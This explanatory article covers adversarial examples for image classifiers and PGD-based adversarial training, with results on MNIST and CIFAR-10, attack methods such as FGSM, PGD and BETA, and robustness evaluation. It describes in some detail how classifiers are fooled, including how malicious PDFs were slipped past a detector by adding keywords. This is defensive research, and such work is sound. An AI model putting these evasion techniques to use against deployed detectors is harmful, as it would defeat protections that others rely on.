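# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: what it achieves on small images and where it falls short

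## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Adversarial training is a method for making models harder to fool. A program alters each training input in this way, and the model learns the correct answer for the altered input. Most of the research concerns models that label images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the version of adversarial training that other researchers have since used as a common point of comparison.

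### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a label. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

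Training sets the network's weights, written together as θ. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) turns the network's scores into a single number that is low when the correct label scores well and high when it scores badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over many images.

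An attacker can hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the network's answer worse. Computing it takes little compute, and most strong attacks start from it.

### The discovery

Spammers had long evaded filters by disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones, and some early research had analysed this kind of evasion for simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) gave a general method that needs only a classifier with a usable gradient. The method moves the input a small step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct answer, pulls it back whenever it is too far from the original, and repeats.

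They tried it on a linear support vector machine trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This older kind of classifier decides by a weighted sum of the pixel values. The program could change the image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, or about six of the 255 levels per pixel if spread evenly. The altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably took it for one. A more practical test used malicious PDF files, which a classifier had to recognise from keyword counts. Deleting things from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the researchers allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past the linear classifier.

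Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the weakness in deep neural networks for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). On photographs, the changes that fooled a network could be too small for people to see. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training images, so the fault could not be specific to one set of weights. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, with a single step along the gradient (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM). No pixel value changed by more than the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

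### How large is a small change?

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values, one entry per value. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value: max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the changed image: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to 0.1 in whichever direction does the most harm.

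Take a grey image of just four pixels, with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Change | New pixel values | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every pixel | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1 | √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 |
| Add 0.2 to the first pixel only | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large in the L2 norm, but in the L∞ norm the single bright spot is twice as large as the evenly spread change, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 would rule out the spot. The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. If an image has d numbers and the attacker changes each by ε, the L∞ norm of the change is ε and the L2 norm is ε√d.

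Researchers want a budget small enough that the correct label stays the same for every image within it. For this reason, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for comparing defences, uses the customary budgets. The limit depends on the kind of image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that people can often still read a handwritten digit under noise with an L∞ norm of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs unrecognisable.

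### Three datasets and their budgets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds very small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet holds photographs of everyday size in a thousand classes. Programs usually crop or shrink these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying them. The input dimension is how many numbers make up one input.

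| Dataset | Image size | Input dimension | Customary L∞ budget | L2 norm if every value moves by the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 6.1 |

The fractions have a denominator of 255 because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of up to eight levels. Some papers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, omit the denominator and give the budget as "8".

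An ImageNet input has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 input and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. The smaller images have larger budgets. The MNIST attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. MNIST digits remain recognizable under such changes because almost all their pixels are either ink or blank paper, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. But 0.3 is still a large budget. Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit at less than 9, and changing every pixel by 0.3 moves an image 8.4. The cap on each pixel keeps the digits distinct, since turning a 3 into an 8 means changing some pixels most of the way from blank to ink.

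### Threat models

A norm and a budget describe how the attacker may change the image. A full threat model also states the attacker's goal and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can always replace the image with another.

An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). With malware, the attacker wants malicious files to be labelled harmless, since nobody gains by making a harmless file look malicious. Attacks also differ in when they happen. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model, rather than poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data during training.

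In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and uses them against the target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF classifiers. They trained a substitute model on only 100 files, labelled by the target, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge.

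An attack transferred from another network can make a network look much more robust than a white-box attack does. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps the image within the perturbation budget after each one. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but only 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. When they made the adversarial images by attacking an independently trained copy instead, the network got 64.2% right. When that copy had been trained only on ordinary images, it got 86.0% right, almost the same as on unaltered photographs.

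Researchers test defences against white-box attackers by default. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because a design seldom stays secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but withstanding every black-box attack does not guarantee that it withstands every white-box one.

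The norm-bounded attacker is a simplification. Real attackers may rotate a picture or put stickers on a road sign, and neither change is small in the L∞ norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small norm-bounded changes does not carry over to more realistic attacks. They defend the setting by arguing that a model that fails even this well-defined test will almost certainly fail the realistic ones too.

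### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Ideally, robustness would be measured as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. An image counts as an error if even one permitted δ causes the model to misclassify it.

Random noise is a poor way to look for such a δ. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact share is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows.

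Researchers therefore measure robustness by attacking the model. The robust accuracy that a paper reports is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those, the reported robust accuracy is 60%. Anyone can check that the 300 altered images fool the model, but the other 600 are only known to have withstood this attack. If a better attack breaks 50 more, the figure drops to 55%, and no later experiment can raise it again. An attack thus gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, for each image separately, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof.

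certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A more thorough attack can lower a network's measured robustness by a little or a lot. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network using PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The network kept 93.2% accuracy when the attack took 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% when it took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

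They also point to a much worse case, an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. This cannot be the true figure, because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

An attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines. The networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack again had a direction to follow and did much better.

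For this reason a serious test includes an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define as one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Even an honest adaptive attack may miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. A robust accuracy is best read as an upper bound that no one has yet lowered, and it deserves more trust the more people have tried.

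### Comparing scores

A budget of 8/255 allows every change that a budget of 4/255 allows, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. How fast it falls differs from model to model. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at 0.3, stayed robust at every L∞ budget up to that value, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a model with 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 is stronger or weaker than one with 50% at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a wide range of budgets instead of reporting it at only one.

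The same caution applies when comparing results across norms. Croce and colleagues keep separate rankings for L∞ and L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 attacker can change a single value by half the full scale, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 8/255. An L2 attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values can change each by only about 0.009, less than a third of the L∞ budget.

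## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work?

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing that image within the budget:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

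- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the network's loss on the changed image x + δ, judged against the original image's correct label y.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Here it holds every δ with an L∞ norm of at most ε.
- The maximum over δ is the most damage the attacker can do to this one image, given these weights.
- E takes the average over images and their labels.
- Training supplies the minimum over θ, by looking for the weights that make this average as low as possible.

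Problems of this form date back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1939. The attacker acts after the weights are chosen and knows what they are, so the formula describes a white-box attack. If ρ(θ) were close to zero, the loss would be low for nearly every image under every permitted change, whichever attack was used.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack is used to find some δ whose loss is at or below it. If the attack is weak, the loss minimised in training may be far lower than ρ(θ), and making it small does not guarantee that ρ(θ) is small. Most of the method's history concerns how strong the attack has to be.

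### One step and many steps

FGSM changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget ε, however small its gradient. This is the best attack when the loss is a linear function of the pixels. If the gradient entries are g₁, g₂, …, a change δ raises such a loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. The L∞ norm limits each pixel separately, so the attacker should push each one to its own limit. This raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), the most that any permitted change can achieve. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, confirm that FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack on linear and logistic regression.

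The loss of a deep network bends, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. PGD therefore computes a new gradient after each of its smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted image. For the L∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues start each attack from a random point within the budget. The method is called "descent" even though the attack increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

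For example, an image might have two pixels, 0.5 and 0.2, with an attack budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example starts the attack at the original image and assumes the gradient signs are (+, −) at every step.

| Step | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, 0.16) | (0.54, 0.16) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.12) | (0.58, 0.12) |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.08) | (0.60, 0.10) |

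The first pixel may not exceed 0.6 and the second may not fall below 0.1, so the third step ends at (0.60, 0.10). FGSM would have reached the same point in one step. The two attacks can give different results when the gradient changes sign between steps. If the second pixel's sign had turned positive at (0.58, 0.12), the third step would have led to (0.60, 0.16), while FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, would still have gone to (0.60, 0.10).

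For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can move from its original value to either limit, but not from one limit to the other.

### The training loop

Training proceeds in batches, which are small groups of images. For each batch, the program does the following.

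1. Add a random change within the budget to every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, take a signed step and project. Repeat until the attack has taken K steps.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with the original correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

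Once the weights change, the altered images are no longer useful because the program made them for the old weights. When the same photograph comes up again, the program attacks it from a new random starting point. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several attacks per image within one batch. They also trained only on altered images, whereas earlier versions of adversarial training had mixed them with unaltered ones.

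The extra computation comes from step 2. For each batch, ordinary training needs one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute a gradient. Each of the K attack steps needs another such pair, so adversarial training needs K + 1 pairs per batch.

| Training method | Attack steps | Pairs of passes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
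| PGD, CIFAR-10 settings | 7 | 8 |
| PGD, MNIST settings | 40 | 41 |

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed training data, but they depend on the weights. Once the weights change, a different alteration may be the worst one, so it is not obvious that the gradient at the old worst point is informative about the new maximum.

A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 deals with this. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in a closed and bounded set S. Suppose that g has a gradient with respect to θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

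∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

Adversarial training finds the worst point, holds it fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient there. For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5 the worst δ is 0.5, and with δ held there, g rises with θ at a rate of 0.5. The maximum over δ is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 0.5 is also 0.5. The slopes match because, although the worst δ shifts as θ changes, a small shift near a maximum barely changes g.

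Real networks break the theorem's conditions in three ways. The mildest is that the loss is usually not smooth. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

The second is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but it isn't guaranteed to lower the loss at worse examples elsewhere.

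The third is more awkward because several different changes may be equally bad, and then the theorem no longer gives a single gradient. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at any one of the worst points is enough to lower the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry's group had shown that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that it must fall when they move the opposite way, which does not follow when there are two worst points. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients at its two worst points are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Moving the weights in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss at the first point at a rate of 1 but raises it at the second at a rate of 2, so the worst-case loss rises, however small the step.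 The direction (−1, −3) lowers both losses, but finding such a direction takes both gradients.

Latorre and colleagues built a training method that uses several worst points at once. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the values passing through it, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for step 3 is therefore mainly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained their networks, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily on both datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is approximate, but that the training works well in practice against the kind of change used in training.

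### How close does PGD come to the worst case?

For a deep network, the loss as a function of the image has many local maxima. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable and used one-step approximations instead. To test this conclusion, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising.

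For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for any one image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those between random points in the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. On a straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the loss has many separate maxima of nearly the same height.

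From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD can stand in for all first-order attacks, meaning those that use only the gradient of the loss. If no such attack finds a much higher loss than PGD does, a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all. They compare this to modern cryptography, which protects against any attacker with a realistic amount of computing time but doesn't guarantee protection against one with unlimited time.

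Restarts cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak, as the researchers acknowledge, and in high dimensions a peak can be rare even if PGD can reach it from most of each pixel's range. Suppose PGD reaches such a peak only from starting points inside a box that spans 98% of the permitted range of every pixel. For an MNIST digit, with its 784 pixels, the box holds 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the starting points, or about one in 7.6 million, and 100,000 restarts would miss it about 99% of the time. Restarts also all follow gradients, so a network with uninformative gradients would stall every one of them at a similar low loss, and the results would look just as well clustered. The study is good evidence that PGD does about as well as a gradient-based method can on these networks, but it is weaker evidence about networks built or trained in other ways, or about attacks that do not use gradients.

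### Why training on one step fails

FGSM needs a quarter of the passes that seven-step PGD does, but training on FGSM examples didn't protect against PGD when Mądry and colleagues tried it on their wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The trained network labelled 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly, but 0.0% of those altered by seven steps of PGD. That was worse than the 4.1% the same network scored against PGD with ordinary training.

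The network also did better on the altered images than on unaltered ones, where it scored 90.3%, even though an attack is supposed to make images harder to classify. The likely reason is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and it produces a very limited set of patterns, in which every pixel is changed by the maximum amount. The network can learn to recognise these patterns and infer the label from them. This is less of a problem with smaller budgets, because the loss is often close enough to linear over small changes that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

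*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) traced another fault to the training objective, which rewards any network with a low loss on one-step examples. A robust network has a low loss on them, but so does a network whose loss surface curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient points the wrong way and the attack produces harmless images.

They found the second kind in an Inception v3 network, a large ImageNet model that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on a one-step attack. For an ordinary Inception v3, the directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. After adversarial training this dropped to 0.02. The gradients were larger on average after training, so small gradients did not explain why the attack failed. The clearest sign was that the adversarially trained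 network mislabelled 26.6% of images when the attacker used that network's gradients, but 36.3% when the attacker made the images on a different, undefended network, even though an attacker with full knowledge of a network ought to do better than one without it.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained cannot weaken them. This improved resistance to transfer attacks. They also devised a stronger one-step attack, which first takes a small random step to leave the curved region. But this attack is not a reliable test of robustness, because the wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.0% against it too, while PGD succeeded against that network every time.

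The failure is often sudden. In catastrophic overfitting, a network gains real robustness over many epochs (passes through the training set), then loses nearly all of it within one. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy against ten-step PGD peaked at 42.6% but was 1.5% by the end of training.

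Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed such a collapse almost batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy against a weaker three-step attack also rose, to 86%, so even testing with a short multi-step attack would have missed the problem. The one early sign was that the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the fall.

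Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed state. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along this line, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. On this account, the weights drift, and nothing pushes them back because the training loss hardly changes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, comparing the FGSM pattern to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted signal that makes a model give a set answer. The two accounts can both be true, since the first describes how the weights reach the collapsed state and the second describes what the network has learned by then.

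### Cheaper training with safeguards

One-step training can work if something prevents the collapse. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that a random start is enough to make FGSM training as effective as PGD training, with each adversarial epoch taking about as much computation as two ordinary ones. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the method as drawing a random change between −ε and ε for each pixel, taking one signed gradient step of 1.25ε and clipping the result. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, repeats each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the image and the weights.

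The random start only partly solved the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) raised the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, where the recipe gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack and PGD training gave 30.65%. The paper also disputes the earlier explanation of why the recipe works. It argues that the random start helps by making the changes smaller on average, and that having more varied examples does not seem to matter much. With a step of 1.25ε, about five pixels in eight reach the limit and the rest stop short of it, so the image stays closer to the original, where a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate.

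Many other safeguards have followed. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes one method that draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget, and another that starts from gradients saved earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) lists methods that adjust the step size for each image. Pan's remedy instead measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far below its best value.

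Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for an image and for its altered copy. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none with it. The networks reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for comparing defences. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, they reached 27.15%, slightly more than a multi-step method that needed about twice as much computation. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights, and it still relies on PGD to detect collapse.

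### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD training asks the network for one thing, the right label on the altered image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could push across a decision boundary. If a network mislabels 15 of 100 images, and an attacker could cause it to mislabel another 35, the robust error is the sum, 50%.

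Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( p(x), p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change of answer within the budget, whether or not the answer is right, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attack now looks for the permitted image whose label probabilities differ most from those of the unaltered image, without using the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) notes that, in practice, this search still uses a few projected gradient steps.

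The main advantage of TRADES is explicit control over the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Robey and colleagues, the best TRADES network scored 81.6% on unaltered images and 47.9% under ten-step PGD, while PGD training scored 83.7% and 46.7%. Under APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, TRADES scored 43.3% and PGD training 44.4%.

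### Is the loss the right thing to maximise?

In all these methods the attacker raises a loss, but the attacker's aim is to make the network choose a wrong label. Researchers train with a loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, because the error itself is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never below the error, so a low loss guarantees a low error. But as Robey and colleagues point out, a high loss does not imply an error, so an attacker can raise the loss without causing a wrong label.

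To put numbers on their example, suppose there are ten classes and one permitted change gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network is very unsure but still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another change gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51. The network is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change and misses the second, which produces an adversarial example.

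Their alternative attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), uses the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The network misclassifies the image if any margin is above zero. BETA runs a separate gradient attack for each wrong label to raise that label's margin, then keeps the change to the image that gives the largest margin. Maximising the margin exactly would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum, so BETA can miss one. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy on the image BETA found. The attack and the training no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, hence the "non-zero-sum game" of the title.

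With ten-step PGD training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end of training, a common problem called robust overfitting. With BETA training, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. But at their best, the two networks were about equally robust to APGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%, so stopping PGD training at the right moment loses very little robustness. BETA also takes much more computation. Robey (2024) acknowledges in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, that BETA computes a change for every class and discards all but one. This requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and would require 999 on ImageNet.

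When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, with far fewer steps. But one of AutoAttack's components, a version of APGD that also targets specific wrong labels, did as well or very slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps.

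## What did Madry et al. achieve on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost about a tenth of its accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network lost almost half. To their knowledge, no earlier network had kept this much accuracy against such a wide range of attacks.

### Handwritten digits

The MNIST network is small. Its two convolutional layers slide 32 and 64 small filters across the image to pick out local patterns, and a further layer of 1,024 units combines the results. With ordinary training, the network labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM had changed them within a budget of 0.3. Training with 40-step PGD at the same budget lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 points. The table gives the PGD-trained network's accuracy when the attacker used that network's gradients, those of an independently trained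 copy, or those of a network with a different design.

| Attack on the MNIST network (ε = 0.3) | Own gradients | Copy's gradients | Other design's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | | |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | 95.7% | |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label, 40 steps | 92.7% | | |
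| PGD on the margin, 40 steps | 94.0% | 97.0% | |
| PGD on the margin, high confidence | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

More computation made the attack stronger. The attack fooled the network on another 1.4% of digits when it took 100 steps instead of 40, and on another 2.8% when it used 20 random starts instead of one. Changing the function the attack maximised had less effect.

In the FGSM row, the attack oddly did slightly better with gradients from a network of another design than with the target network's own. The gap is only 20 digits in 10,000, too few to prove anything, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale in their Inception network.

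### Small photographs

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a ResNet, a common design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They made the layers ten times wider than in the standard version and varied the training photographs with random crops and mirror flips. The attack used in training took seven steps, and the strongest attack used in testing took 20 steps of the same size. They found that other attack settings didn't lower the accuracy much further.

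With ordinary training, the wide network correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered test photographs and 3.5% of those attacked with 20-step PGD. PGD training raised accuracy under this attack by 42.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 7.9 points.

| Attack on the wide CIFAR-10 network (ε = 8/255) | Own gradients | PGD-trained copy's gradients | Ordinarily trained copy's gradients |
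|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | | |
| PGD on the margin, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | |

Adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained copy hardly work against an adversarially trained network, so an attacker without the weights does best by adversarially training the copy too, which takes a lot of computation. But when both networks were wide and ordinarily trained, examples made on one with seven-step PGD reduced the other's accuracy to 0.0%.

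On MNIST, Madry and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and measured the angle between their gradients on the same digit. The gradients were somewhat aligned in ordinarily trained pairs and much less aligned in pairs trained on FGSM examples. A change to a digit that causes an error in one FGSM-trained network is therefore less likely to cause an error in the other.

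They also concluded that larger networks resist transferred attacks better, but their figures support this only weakly. When the attacker used a PGD-trained copy of the same width, the narrow PGD-trained network scored 57.7% and the wide one 64.2%. But the wide network had higher clean accuracy to begin with, and the attack lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 21.7 for the narrow one.

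### Larger networks

Adversarial training needs a boundary between labels that avoids the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, whereas ordinary training only needs one that separates the images as points. A straight line that separates the points may still cut through the boxes, so the boundary may have to be much more complicated. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust classification to require larger networks.

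On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a small network of 2 and 4 filters and 64 units, then repeatedly doubled every layer until it reached the size of their main network, 16 times larger. With PGD training, the small networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could produce an accurate classifier at the same size. Always predicting the same label is right only about one time in ten, but an attacker can't change the prediction. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell.

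On CIFAR-10 they compared the standard ResNet with the wide one. Each cell gives the narrow network's figure first and the wide network's second.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD | Loss on the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7%, 95.2% | 27.5%, 32.7% | 0.8%, 3.5% | 0.00357, 0.00371 |
| FGSM | 87.4%, 90.3% | 90.9%, 95.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0115, 0.00557 |
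| PGD | 79.4%, 87.3% | 51.7%, 56.1% | 43.7%, 45.8% | 1.11, 0.0218 |

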